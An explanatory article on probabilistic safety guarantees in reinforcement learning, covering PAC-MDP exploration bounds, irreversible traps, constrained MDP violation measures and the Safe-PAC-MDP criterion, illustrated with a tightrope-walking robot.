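# Probabilistic safety guarantees for learning-based control: what exploration theorems promise and what they assume

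## Why can a learning controller not simply try every action?

A controller is a device or program, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, that steers a physical system. Engineers usually design one from a model of that system. Where nobody has a good model, a controller can instead learn by acting and recording what follows. The standard framework for this is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a numerical score. A program that learns what its actions do by taking them will also take bad ones, and on an aircraft or in a hospital some bad actions do permanent damage. Researchers in the field of *safe exploration* look for algorithms that avoid this, and they have proved for some of them that, with high probability, the controller will learn to act well and will cause no disaster while it learns.

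The running example comes from *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021), which begins with Philippe Petit in 1974, about to walk a tightrope between two buildings, each a thousand feet tall. Any sensible walker would first practise on a rope of similar length a few feet above the ground, where a fall would only cause a bruise. The question is how a robot in Petit's place can learn to cross the high rope without ever falling.

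### States, actions and unknown probabilities

The learner is the *agent*. At every moment it is in some *state*, which here consists of a rope and a position on it, such as "practice, 4 metres" or "real, 4 metres". In each state it can choose between *actions*, such as a short step forward, a long step forward or a step back. A *state-action pair* is one action taken in one state. Whether an action is safe depends on the state, so safety is defined for the pair. The same long step may be harmless on the low rope and fatal on the high one. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state.

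Each action takes the agent to a new state, partly by chance. The *transition probability* T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, a long step might carry the robot half a metre forward with probability 0.97 and leave it off balance with probability 0.03. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. Each action also earns a *reward*, which is a score: 1 for reaching the far side, −1 for hitting the ground, and 0 otherwise. The agent's task is to maximize its expected total reward. Most theories reduce later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100, and the reward for a crossing that takes 50 steps shrinks from 1 to about 0.6.

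A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor. An agent that knew all five would have nothing to learn, because it could compute the best policy before stepping onto the rope, much as a navigation program plans a route from a map.

In the learning problem, the physics of rope and gait determine the transition probabilities, but the agent doesn't know them at the start. In Roderick and colleagues' version it does know the rewards, so it can tell that the ground is bad but not which steps end there. It learns about a state-action pair by taking that action in that state and recording the result. Each try gives only one outcome, so estimating a probability takes many tries. For example, 30 wobbles in a thousand tries suggest a wobble rate near 3%. *Exploration* means taking actions in order to learn what they do. An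 agent that doesn't explore may settle on the first tolerable policy and never discover that the long step is quicker and just as steady.

### Mistakes the agent cannot undo

A learning controller can try every action if it can always recover from the results. Formally, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other under some policy, a property that Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call *ergodicity* in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. A helicopter does not meet this condition, because it cannot fly back to its starting state after a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel criticize the practice of presenting ergodicity as a harmless technicality, although most physical systems would break before the agent had explored them to any useful extent.

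People do not learn by trying every action. In Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, a novice with a radio-controlled helicopter spins up the blades until it barely lifts, sets it down, and for a long while flies low enough that cutting the power would still land it safely. A driver who wants to master snow looks for a wide open space. A skier avoids the slope into a valley that has no lift. The skier might be unhurt in that valley but would have no way back, so "irreversible" covers more than injury and wreckage.

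Expected reward can hide this kind of loss. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and runs through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher expected reward per trip, about 89 points against 80. But a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries, so the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip onwards. The robot has about a 5% chance of surviving 300 trips through the crowd.

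Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a much more general result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. It covers agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. If the true environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever, the agent will with probability 1 end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. For a capable machine in the real world, incapacitation amounts to a severe loss of ability. The definition of optimality allows these outcomes because it compares the agent only with the best policy from its current situation, and once the agent has been destroyed, every policy is equally good.

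### Heaven or Hell

Even a clever agent cannot always work out which untried actions are dangerous. The smallest example is the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025). The agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it has tried neither.

Suppose an agent is in one of two possible worlds. In world A, the left-hand action leads to Heaven, where every later step brings reward 1, and the right-hand action leads to Hell, where every later step brings 0. World B has the two swapped. The agent can never leave either place. Before its first action it has no data that differ between A and B, so it must choose left with the same probability p in both. Its chance of reaching Heaven is then p in world A and 1 − p in world B, and the smaller of these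 is at most one half. No algorithm can therefore guarantee better than even odds in both worlds, and more computing power does not help, because the input to the computation is identical. Over T steps, the wrong choice earns T − 1 less reward than the right one. The first action reveals which world the agent is in, but by then it can no longer change its choice.

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) describes a version of this problem with two environments in which the first output decides all future credit, and concludes that no single system can perform well in both.

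*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a model in which the agent may also abstain. In each round the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a ready-made policy whose reward is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. The policy does well on one familiar input, and its reward changes with distance from that input at a rate of at most L. When the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what reward it would have received by committing.

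Suppose that all T inputs lie at distance T from the familiar one. Committing might earn 1 each time, or it might earn 1 − LT, a huge loss, and the agent can find out which only by committing. If it never commits, it gives up T points in the good case, and if it commits even once, it loses LT − 1 in the bad one. So every algorithm has a case in which its shortfall grows in proportion to T. Even an agent that never commits can avoid the huge loss only if somebody has supplied an action that is sure to be harmless.

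It follows that any guarantee of safety *during* learning must rest on something the agent did not learn by trial. (Many theorems escape the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, for instance because someone resets the system after each attempt. That assumes the danger away.) Three kinds of prior knowledge recur in the theorems that face it:

- a safe region to start from, such as the practice rope;
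- a known similarity between situations, such as the likeness of the low rope to the high one;
- a mentor, an experienced walker who will show the next step when the agent asks.

Plaut and colleagues would object to calling the last of these prior knowledge, since their agent starts with none and gets its information from outside as it goes. But their theorem still assumes that a mentor is available and that its example is worth following, which the agent could not have learned by trial.

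The robot usually needs these ingredients together. The safe region gives it somewhere to begin, and the similarity lets it learn about the high rope by walking the practice one.

### Reading "with probability at least 1−δ"

The theorems typically guarantee that, if the assumptions hold, the agent never takes a dangerous action with probability at least 1−δ, where the user picks δ. With δ = 0.05, if someone ran the algorithm from scratch a great many times on one MDP that satisfies the assumptions, the agent would take no dangerous action at any step in at least 95% of the runs.

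The probability is over the outcomes the agent happens to see and any random choices it makes. Those outcomes can be misleading: if a long step unbalances the robot 3% of the time, there is still a nearly 5% chance that 100 practice steps will all go smoothly (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), and the agent's records will then contain no failures. The allowance δ covers such runs.

The 95% guarantee depends on its assumptions being true. Suppose the designer assumes that the two ropes behave alike, but the high one sways in the wind. The guarantee then doesn't apply to the high rope, even if the practice data are accurate. Someone who is 90% sure of the assumptions and has a theorem with δ = 0.01 can conclude only that the agent is safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. Making δ smaller could raise that figure to at most 90%.

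*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes that the starting states are safe and that the safety of a state changes with distance at no more than a known rate. The agent keeps a *confidence interval* for each quantity it estimates, which is a range around the estimate that contains the true value with a stated probability. The proof defines a "good event", in which all the intervals contain their true values at every state and every time, and shows that it has probability at least 1−δ. The rest of the proof uses no probability. If the good event occurs, each new state is safe because the agent approves it only when the worst value in the interval of a neighbouring approved state leaves enough margin. Since the starting states are safe, it follows by induction that every approved state is safe.

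The meaning of δ varies between papers. In Moldovan and Abbeel's paper, δ is the safety level itself, so a larger δ means more safety. Their probability also averages over the agent's beliefs about which MDP it is in, not only over the randomness within that MDP.

The usual tool for showing that all the intervals are likely to hold at once is the *union bound*. Under this bound, the probability that at least one of several bad things happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If two intervals each have a 5% chance of missing their true values, the chance that at least one misses is 10% when the misses never coincide, 9.75% when they are independent, and 5% when they always coincide. The 10% bound holds in every case, so it suits learning algorithms, whose data are seldom independent.

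Proofs use the bound backwards, sharing out a total allowance in advance. Let the practice rope have ten positions and three actions, so 30 state-action pairs, and let the designer accept a 3% chance that any interval is wrong. Each interval may then fail with probability 0.1%. The price is more practice. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its true value, pinning down one pair's wobble rate to within five percentage points takes about 840 tries at a 3% failure chance and about 1,520 at 0.1%. With a thousand times as many pairs the figure rises only to about 2,900, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of intervals. (That is the cost per pair, of course, and there are now 30,000 of them.)

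Roderick and colleagues' algorithm recomputes an interval whenever new data come in and stops counting data for a state-action pair after m tries, so each of the |S| × |A| pairs can produce up to m intervals. Each interval is assigned a failure chance of δ/(2|S||A|m). These add up to δ/2, which leaves the other half of δ for the other possible failures in the proof.

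## What does a PAC-MDP guarantee promise, and why does it say nothing about safety?

Roderick and colleagues built their safe algorithm by extending an older one that has a PAC-MDP guarantee, which covers learning but not safety. The proof of that guarantee explains why agents using such algorithms seek out whatever they have not yet tried, a behaviour that a safe algorithm has to restrain.

### From labelled examples to control

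PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Leslie Valiant introduced the idea in 1984 for classification tasks, such as telling pictures of the letter P from other pictures. A PAC learner uses labelled examples to choose a rule that, with probability at least 1−δ ("probably"), has an error rate of at most ε ("approximately correct"). The number of examples it needs may grow only as a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the problem size n, so it can grow like n³ but not like 2ⁿ.

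Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a reinforcement learning agent's actions affect what it gets to see, whereas a classifier's guesses have no effect on which example comes next. For example, a robot that keeps stepping backwards learns nothing about the far end of the rope.

Fiechter got around this in 1994 by giving the agent a reset action that returns it to a fixed starting state. Kearns and Singh then removed the reset with E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"). E3 tracks which states it has sampled well and makes two plans, one for reward within those states and one for the quickest way out of them. Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-Max (2002) needs only one plan. In 2003 Kakade gave the definition that later authors have treated as standard.

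### Counting mistakes

Let V\*(s) be the expected discounted total reward from state s under the best policy. Let V^{A_t}(s_t) be what the learning algorithm itself can expect from its current state s_t, including the cost of any exploring it has yet to do. The *sample complexity of exploration* is the number of steps t at which

V^{A_t}(s_t) < V\*(s_t) − ε.

The sample complexity of exploration is the number of steps at which the algorithm's expected discounted return is more than ε below the best achievable from its current state. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, for every ε and δ, this number stays below a polynomial in |S|, |A|, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ) with probability at least 1−δ. Authors usually scale rewards to between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 this maximum is 100, so ε = 1 is one per cent of it.

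The count of mistakes covers the agent's whole life, with no deadline by which they must stop. Suppose the MDP contains a room whose door opens once in a million steps. The agent will make a beginner's mistakes when it first gets in, and no algorithm could have made them earlier. *Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP* (2019) gives the same reason for counting this way. The agent also never has to report that it has finished learning.

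### Optimism about the unknown

R-Max works as follows.

1. The agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state, n(s, a), and how often each next state followed, n(s, a, s′).
2. It treats a state-action pair as *known* once n(s, a) reaches a threshold m, and as *unknown* until then.
3. It builds a model of the MDP. For a known pair the model contains the average reward and the observed frequencies n(s, a, s′)/n(s, a). For an unknown pair it contains the highest value that any pair could have, 1/(1−γ).
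4. It computes the best policy for this model and follows it. When another pair becomes known, it updates the model and plans again.

Every unknown state-action pair, then, has the highest possible value in the model. The agent heads for one unless it is already acting near-optimally or is unlikely to reach one. If the pair is poor, the agent learns this by taking it m times.

*Model-based interval estimation*, or MBIE, uses its data on a pair as they arrive, whereas R-Max ignores them until the m-th try. MBIE keeps a confidence interval for each pair's reward and another for its transition probabilities, and plans as if the true MDP were the most favourable one that the intervals allow. The agent can find that MDP easily by moving w/2 of probability from the worst next states to the best one, where w is the width of the transition interval. Suppose the robot has estimated that a long step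 goes well with probability 0.97 and unbalances it with probability 0.03. With w = 0.04, MBIE plans with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. With w = 0.06 or more, it plans as if a long step never unbalanced the robot.

MBIE's practical advantage over R-Max is that it can explore less. In a row of slot machines, which is an MDP with one state, R-Max plays every machine m times, while MBIE stops playing a machine once the top of its confidence interval falls below the top of another's. In larger problems, as Roderick and colleagues describe it, R-Max explores exhaustively, while MBIE visits only states that might lie on the way to the goal. The worst-case bounds do not reflect this advantage, because Strehl and Littman could not prove a better bound for MBIE than Kakade had proved for R-Max.

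### How many tries one pair needs

MBIE measures the distance between the estimated and the true transition probabilities by the *L1 distance*: take the difference for each possible next state, drop the signs, and add them up. The result is between 0 and 2. After n tries of a pair, the true probabilities lie within

w = √(2[ln(2^|S| − 2) + ln(1/δ_T)]/n)

of the estimated ones, except with probability at most δ_T. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, credit this bound to Weissman and colleagues.

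The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. The L1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any group of next states. Only 2^|S| − 2 groups can have an error, because the empty group always has probability 0 and the full one probability 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, each group has at most an e^(−nw²/2) chance of being off by w/2 or more, and the union bound multiplies that by the number of groups. Setting the product equal to δ_T and solving for w gives the formula.

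With 100 states, δ_T = 10⁻⁶ and a target width of 0.05, ln(2¹⁰⁰ − 2) is about 69.3 and ln(10⁶) is about 13.8. Twice their sum is 166.3, and dividing by 0.05² gives about 66,500 tries of a single state-action pair. Most of these tries are due to the number of states. Doubling the states to 200 raises the figure to about 122,000, while lowering δ_T a millionfold raises it only to about 77,600. Halving the width to 0.025 quadruples it. With three actions there are 300 pairs, so the total is nearly 20 million tries, or about 230 days at one per second.

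A width of 0.05 is still far too coarse for the theorem when γ = 0.99. Strehl and Littman bound the error in a policy's value by γw/(1−γ)² when the rewards are exactly right. Here that is 495, on a scale that ends at 100. Getting the bound down to 1 takes a width of about 0.0001, and therefore more than 16 billion tries per pair. (These are worst-case figures. MBIE doesn't wait for m tries before it uses its data, and Strehl and Littman found in experiments that it performs better with m very large or even infinite, if the cost of computation is ignored.)

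### Why the mistakes run out

The proof for MBIE starts by assuming that every interval contains its true value. The true MDP is then one of those MBIE could have chosen. Because MBIE chose the most favourable one, the value its model predicts is at least V\*.

Let p be the probability that the agent takes an unknown pair in the H steps starting from a given step, where H is large enough that discounting makes all later rewards negligible. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, H is about 460.

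If p is below roughly ε(1−γ), the agent will almost certainly spend the window on known pairs. Its model is accurate there, so it will collect about as much as the model predicts, which is at least V\*. The errors from the model, the cut-off at H and the chance p are each at most ε/3, so the step is not a mistake.

If p is larger, the step may be a mistake, but it has at least that chance of soon leading to a visit to an unknown pair. A pair becomes known after m visits, so there can be at most |S||A|m such visits. There are on the order of H/(ε(1−γ)) mistaken steps per visit, and an extra factor of ln(1/δ) allows for unlucky runs. The number of mistakes is therefore polynomial, because m is. With the m that Strehl and Littman need, about |S|/(ε²(1−γ)⁴), the total is about |S|²|A|/(ε³(1−γ)⁶), leaving out constants and logarithms.

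### The best achievable count

That bound was far from the best possible. Strehl and colleagues traced the |S|² to R-Max's need for an accurate estimate of every one of its |S|²|A| transition probabilities. Their Delayed Q-learning algorithm estimates only the value of each state-action pair, so its bound scales with |S||A|, but the bound depends worse on ε and γ. Lattimore and Hutter's *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) then proved upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors, though the upper bound covers only MDPs in which each action has at most two possible next states.

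The strongest result for the general case comes from Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*. Their algorithm partly replaces the estimated reward of an uncertain pair with a reward for the uncertainty itself. With probability at least 1−δ, it is ε-optimal on all but about

|S||A|/(ε²(1−γ)³) + |S|²|A|/(ε(1−γ)²)

steps, again leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term equals the known lower bound, which no algorithm can beat. It dominates whenever ε is at most 1/(|S|(1−γ)), so for small ε the question is settled up to logarithms. For larger ε there is still a gap. With 100 states, three actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the two terms are equal and add up to 600 million steps. The same numbers put into the MBIE bound give 3 × 10¹⁶.

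Researchers have also settled the episodic problem, in which the agent restarts after every H steps. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) gives the rate as about |S||A|H³/ε² episodes. This result does not transfer to an agent that never restarts, because an episode can be ε-optimal as a whole and still contain steps that are not (*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2020).

### Disasters within the allowance

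Strehl and colleagues state that the PAC-MDP definition does not limit when the algorithm acts poorly, or how poorly. A bound of 600 million mistaken steps is therefore of little use to a tightrope walker, since a single mistake can cause a fall, and the definition counts a fall on the tenth step the same as a slightly slow crossing.

Optimism makes early disasters likely. Suppose a long step on the high rope has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a fall, and R-Max needs 66,500 tries before it treats that state-action pair as known. The agent's chance of surviving them all is about 0.13%. In tests by Roderick and colleagues on a grid with dangerous cells, R-Max reached 5,016 unsafe states on average, while MBIE reached 85.

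An agent can be dangerous even if it never makes a mistake that a PAC-MDP guarantee counts. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays on a tightrope and 0 forever after a fall, with a discount factor of 0.99. A policy that never falls has a value of 100. A policy with a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling at each step has a value of about 99.02, so with ε = 1 every step counts as near-optimal. The robot still has a 63% chance of falling within 10,000 steps.

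The guarantee covers only the policy that the algorithm outputs after N episodes. Steier motivates guarantees of this family with a clinical trial, which must not give patients a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes. But the guarantee does not protect the patients treated during the N episodes, some of whom will get the harmful treatment if the algorithm has to learn that it is harmful.

### Near-optimal at the bottom of a trap

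The PAC-MDP theorem for MBIE holds in any finite MDP, including those with traps, because the definition compares the agent with V\*(s_t), the best value from its *current* state. It therefore holds even in the Heaven or Hell problem, where no algorithm can guarantee better than even odds of reaching Heaven. An agent that picks Hell makes one counted mistake. After that, the best possible value is 0 and the agent gets 0, so every later step counts as optimal. Likewise, a robot that falls, breaks its leg, and can't recover makes no further counted mistakes.

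Theorists chose this benchmark deliberately. Kearns and Singh considered requiring near-optimal reward from the starting state, but rejected the idea because early mistakes are inevitable in an unknown environment and discounting makes them impossible to make up for. They instead required E3 to find a near-optimal policy from whichever state it ended in. Strehl and Littman give the example of a first action that leads irrevocably to either a rich world or a poor one, and call it unfair to penalize a learner for the wrong arbitrary choice. That is reasonable for comparing learning algorithms, but a safety guarantee has to cover the irreversible mistake that this benchmark leaves out.

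Strehl and Littman also define *average loss*, a measure based on the rewards the agent actually receives, and prove that it is low with high probability for every PAC-MDP algorithm. Average loss also compares the agent with the best policy from each visited state, so it too can be low for an agent stuck in a bad state.

### Trying everything forever

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues about destroyed and incapacitated agents concerns *strong asymptotic optimality*, a more demanding standard than PAC-MDP. This standard requires that, in every environment with computable probabilities, the gap between the agent's value and the best value from its current situation shrink to zero with probability 1. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed an agent that meets this standard and explores more when it expects to learn more.

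The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called *No Heaven*, is that no course of action has a value that approaches 1, where 1 is the value of maximal reward forever. The agent can still receive maximal reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't do so for most of the period it cares about.

Under that assumption, for every event E, the probability is 1 that E either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays *accessible* if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If E is "the agent is destroyed", E becoming inaccessible means that the agent is incapacitated. The theorem also covers good events.

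The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent tries some plan n times and then never again. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent next tries the plan, and then gives maximal reward forever. The agent's data fit both environments equally well. In the second one, whenever the agent could try the plan again, doing so would be worth 1, but it chooses something worth less, so the gap between its value and the optimal value never closes. This contradicts asymptotic optimality, so the agent must try every plan infinitely often. If each try has, say, at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the probability that it survives k tries is at most 0.99ᵏ, which goes to zero.

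One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, and to keep jumping if it survived.

This proof does not apply directly to finite MDPs, because no MDP on the same states can change its behaviour after the n-th try, but the reasoning can be adapted. If the agent gives up an action in a state to which it keeps returning, there is an MDP in which that action nearly always leads to permanent maximal reward and the agent has merely been unlucky n times. Such bad luck is extremely improbable but possible, so giving up the action would violate a guarantee that holds with probability 1 in every finite MDP. Unless the agent is already doing nearly as well as possible, it must therefore keep trying the action, and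 if the action can be fatal, the agent will eventually die.

This conclusion doesn't apply to a PAC-MDP algorithm. It can stop exploring a state-action pair after a finite number of tries, because δ allows it to be wrong with a small probability and ε allows it to accept a slightly suboptimal policy. R-Max stops after m tries, but when m is in the tens of thousands, that limit is unlikely to protect the robot on the high rope.

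## What can "safe while learning" mean?

A limit on the number of mistakes does not protect the robot on the high rope, so a safety guarantee needs a separate condition on harm. The conditions researchers have used range from letting the robot fall on every attempt while it learns to requiring that it take no dangerous action, however long it runs.

### Limits on expected cost

Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, in which each action has a cost as well as a reward. The agent usually works in episodes of H steps. A policy meets the constraint if its expected total cost per episode is at most a limit b. For the tightrope robot, let a fall cost 1 and everything else 0, and let b be 0.05. A policy that falls on 4% of crossings then meets the constraint.

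A constraint on expected cost suits harms that add up. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a drone, which can use a lot of energy for a while but must not empty its battery. The constraint works poorly for falls, because expected cost is an average over runs. An expected cost of 1 could mean one unit of damage in every run, or 100 units in one run out of a hundred and none in the rest. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, replace the average with a damage budget (zero in the strictest case) that, with probability one, no single run exceeds. The agent has to remember how much damage it has already done, because that determines what it may still do.

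Some CMDP theorems apply the constraint only to the policy returned after learning. The strongest result of this kind is in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026). Ignoring constants and logarithms, |S||A|H³/ε² episodes are enough to find a policy that is within ε of optimal and exceeds the limit by at most ε, the same number as for learning without a constraint. If the returned policy may not exceed the limit at all, the number rises to |S||A|H⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ measures how much room the constraint leaves. With H = 50 and ζ = 5, that is 100 times as many episodes. Even with this stricter guarantee, the robot may fall during the episodes it spends learning.

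### Violations that cancel

To limit harm during learning, theorists add up the violations over all K episodes. Let C_k be the expected total cost of the policy that the agent follows in episode k. There are two ways to add:

- the *soft* violation, max(0, Σ(C_k − b)), adds everything first and then drops a negative total;
- the *hard* violation, Σ max(0, C_k − b), counts only the episodes that exceed the limit.

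*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) gives an example in which the cost is one unit below the limit in odd-numbered episodes and one unit above it in even-numbered ones. After 100 episodes, 50 have broken the constraint. The soft violation is 0 and the hard violation is 50.

The difference matters for a theorem by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. They call a policy *strictly safe* if its expected cost c₀ is below the limit b. Suppose the agent knows c₀ for such a policy but doesn't know the policy itself. Their algorithm learns under a limit slightly tighter than b and relaxes it towards b as the data accumulate. Its total violation then stays below a constant, however many episodes there are. But this is the soft violation, so episodes below b can offset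 episodes above it, and the constant does not limit how many episodes exceed b.

The same theorem bounds the *regret*, which is the total reward the agent loses over K episodes compared with the best policy that meets the constraint. The bound grows as √K, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, object to cancellation because some harms do not average out. In automated anaesthesia, for example, a few serious breaches of a threshold may do irreversible harm. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, also tightens the limit, by a margin that shrinks no faster than the algorithm's errors. This keeps the hard violation constant, up to logarithmic factors. A strictly safe policy must exist, and the algorithm must be given that policy's distance below the limit, but not the policy itself.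 The guarantee comes with a larger regret, which grows as K^(5/6). After a million episodes, leaving out constants, that is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for a regret of √K.

### No violation in any episode

An agent that starts with a strictly safe policy can avoid violations altogether, and Liu and colleagues give an algorithm for this case.

1. It follows the known policy until even a pessimistic estimate puts that policy's cost below the midpoint between c₀ and b.
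2. From then on, before each episode, it estimates the costs pessimistically and the rewards optimistically, with a margin that depends on how little data it has.
3. Among the policies whose pessimistic cost is at most b, it follows the one with the highest optimistic reward.

With probability at least 1−δ, every policy the agent follows in the K episodes meets the constraint, and regret still grows only as √K. Regret is also proportional to 1/(b − c₀), where b is the limit on cost and c₀ is the cost of a policy already known to be safe, so learning is slow when that policy only just meets the constraint.

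Kitamura and colleagues extend this to problems with a huge number of states, provided that the transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state-action pair. The agent again needs a known strictly safe policy. The number of episodes in which it must use that policy grows only with the logarithm of K, and neither the regret nor the computing time depends on the number of states. As in Liu and colleagues' result, the regret grows as √K divided by the known policy's margin of safety. Nobody has yet shown whether the √K term must depend on the margin in this way.

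Accidents can still happen under "zero violation" in all of these theorems. With b = 0.05, a robot that falls on 4% of its crossings has zero violation, even though it falls about 40 times in 1,000 episodes.

Lowering the limit b doesn't solve this. With b = 0, no policy can be strictly safe, because costs are never negative. To keep the chance of any fall in K episodes below δ, the designer could set b = δ/K and apply the union bound. Then 1/(b − c₀) is at least K/δ, and Liu and colleagues' regret bound grows at least as fast as K^(3/2). Regret can't exceed H per episode, or HK in total, so the bound no longer shows that the agent learns anything.

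### A constraint at every step

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) puts the limit on each transition instead of the episode's total. An action is unsafe if any next state it could lead to, however improbable, would break the limit. A state is unsafe if all its actions are. An action that stays within the limit can therefore still be unsafe because it may lead to an unsafe state, so the algorithm has to work backwards from the last step of the episode, keeping at each step only the actions whose possible next states are all safe at the following step.

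Their algorithm stays inside the resulting *safe subgraph* in every episode, with a regret that grows as √K. It needs a lot of prior knowledge:

- one safe subgraph to start with, including its safety values;
- for every state-action pair, the list of next states that can follow, though not their probabilities;
- features in which both the transition probabilities and the safety values are linear.

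Shi and colleagues argue that every safe algorithm needs the list of possible next states. If the agent wrongly considers an unsafe next state possible, it may reject the best action forever. If it overlooks an unsafe state that is possible, it will eventually end up there.

Wei and colleagues drop the safe starting knowledge and assume only that every state has some safe action. The agent must find these actions, so violations are unavoidable. They prove that the hard violation must grow at least as fast as √K in the worst case, and their algorithm achieves that rate. It takes risks early to find the safe actions quickly and use them for the rest of the time, which makes it a poor fit for systems where an early failure would be catastrophic.

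*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026), the newest result, assumes even less. A safe policy has to exist from the starting state, but the agent doesn't need to know it, and other states may have no safe action. The hard violation again grows as √K in the worst case, but only as a power of log K if every action that breaks the limit does so by at least some fixed amount. This slower growth is a large improvement for harms that a system can absorb, such as wear on a machine, but it does not help where the first violation is fatal.

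### Risk per step and risk per lifetime

"Safe at every step" can mean that each step, taken on its own, is harmless with high probability, or that, with high probability, all the steps are harmless. Roderick and colleagues warn against confusing the two.

At the earlier risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, the chance of at least one disaster after n steps is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ:

| Steps | Chance of at least one disaster |
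|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

A robot that takes two steps a second completes 10,000 in under an hour and a half. Keeping the total risk over those steps at 5% requires a risk per step of about 1 in 200,000. If the robot runs indefinitely, no fixed risk per step above zero can keep the total at 5%.

A safety guarantee for an endless run therefore requires actions that carry no risk, and the allowed failure probability δ has to cover something else. In Roderick and colleagues' theorem, δ covers the chance that some confidence interval is wrong. If every interval is correct, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs.

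### The Safe-PAC-MDP criterion

Roderick and colleagues combine this promise with the PAC-MDP limit on mistakes. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a negative reward marks a dangerous action. An algorithm is *Safe-PAC-MDP* if, for every ε and δ, both of these hold with probability at least 1−δ:

- R(s_t, a_t) ≥ 0 at every step t, without end;
- the number of steps at which V^A(p_t) < V^{π\*_safe}(p_t) − ε is at most a polynomial in |S|, |A|, 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1−γ), 1/τ and H_com.

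V^A(p_t) is the reward the algorithm can expect after the history p_t, and π\*_safe is the *safe-optimal policy*, which replaces the optimal policy as the benchmark. The number τ is the minimum transition probability, a known number below which no possible outcome's probability falls. H_com is a number of steps within which the agent has at least an even chance of getting from any state to any other without leaving safe territory. (The published definition has the inequality the other way round, which would count the steps on which the agent does well.)

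Without the first condition, the criterion would permit the disasters that R-Max and MBIE run into, and without the second, an agent could satisfy it by never leaving its starting area.

Since the agent knows the rewards, it knows which actions are immediately dangerous, but it has to learn about *delayed danger*. When a tightrope walker loses balance, the reward is still 0. The negative reward comes when the walker hits the ground, and by then no action can prevent it.

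Roderick and colleagues certify sets of state-action pairs instead of single pairs to rule out delayed danger. A set is *closed* if it contains at least one action for every state that its pairs could lead to. An agent that starts in a closed set can stay inside forever by taking only actions from it. A *safe set* is a closed set with no negative rewards.

For example, suppose a walker is steady, wobbling or falling. A short step leaves a steady walker steady or, occasionally, wobbling. A wobbling walker becomes steady again by crouching but may start to fall by hurrying on. A falling walker gets a reward of −1 whatever the action. The pairs "steady, short step" and "wobbling, crouch" form a safe set. Without the second pair, the set would not be closed, because a short step can lead to wobbling. "Wobbling, hurry on" cannot belong to any safe set, even though its reward is 0.

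The designer gives the agent an *initial safe set*, Z₀, which contains the starting state. The agent must be able to get from any state in Z₀ to any other without leaving Z₀, so that it can practise without getting stuck. For the robot, Z₀ would be the practice rope.

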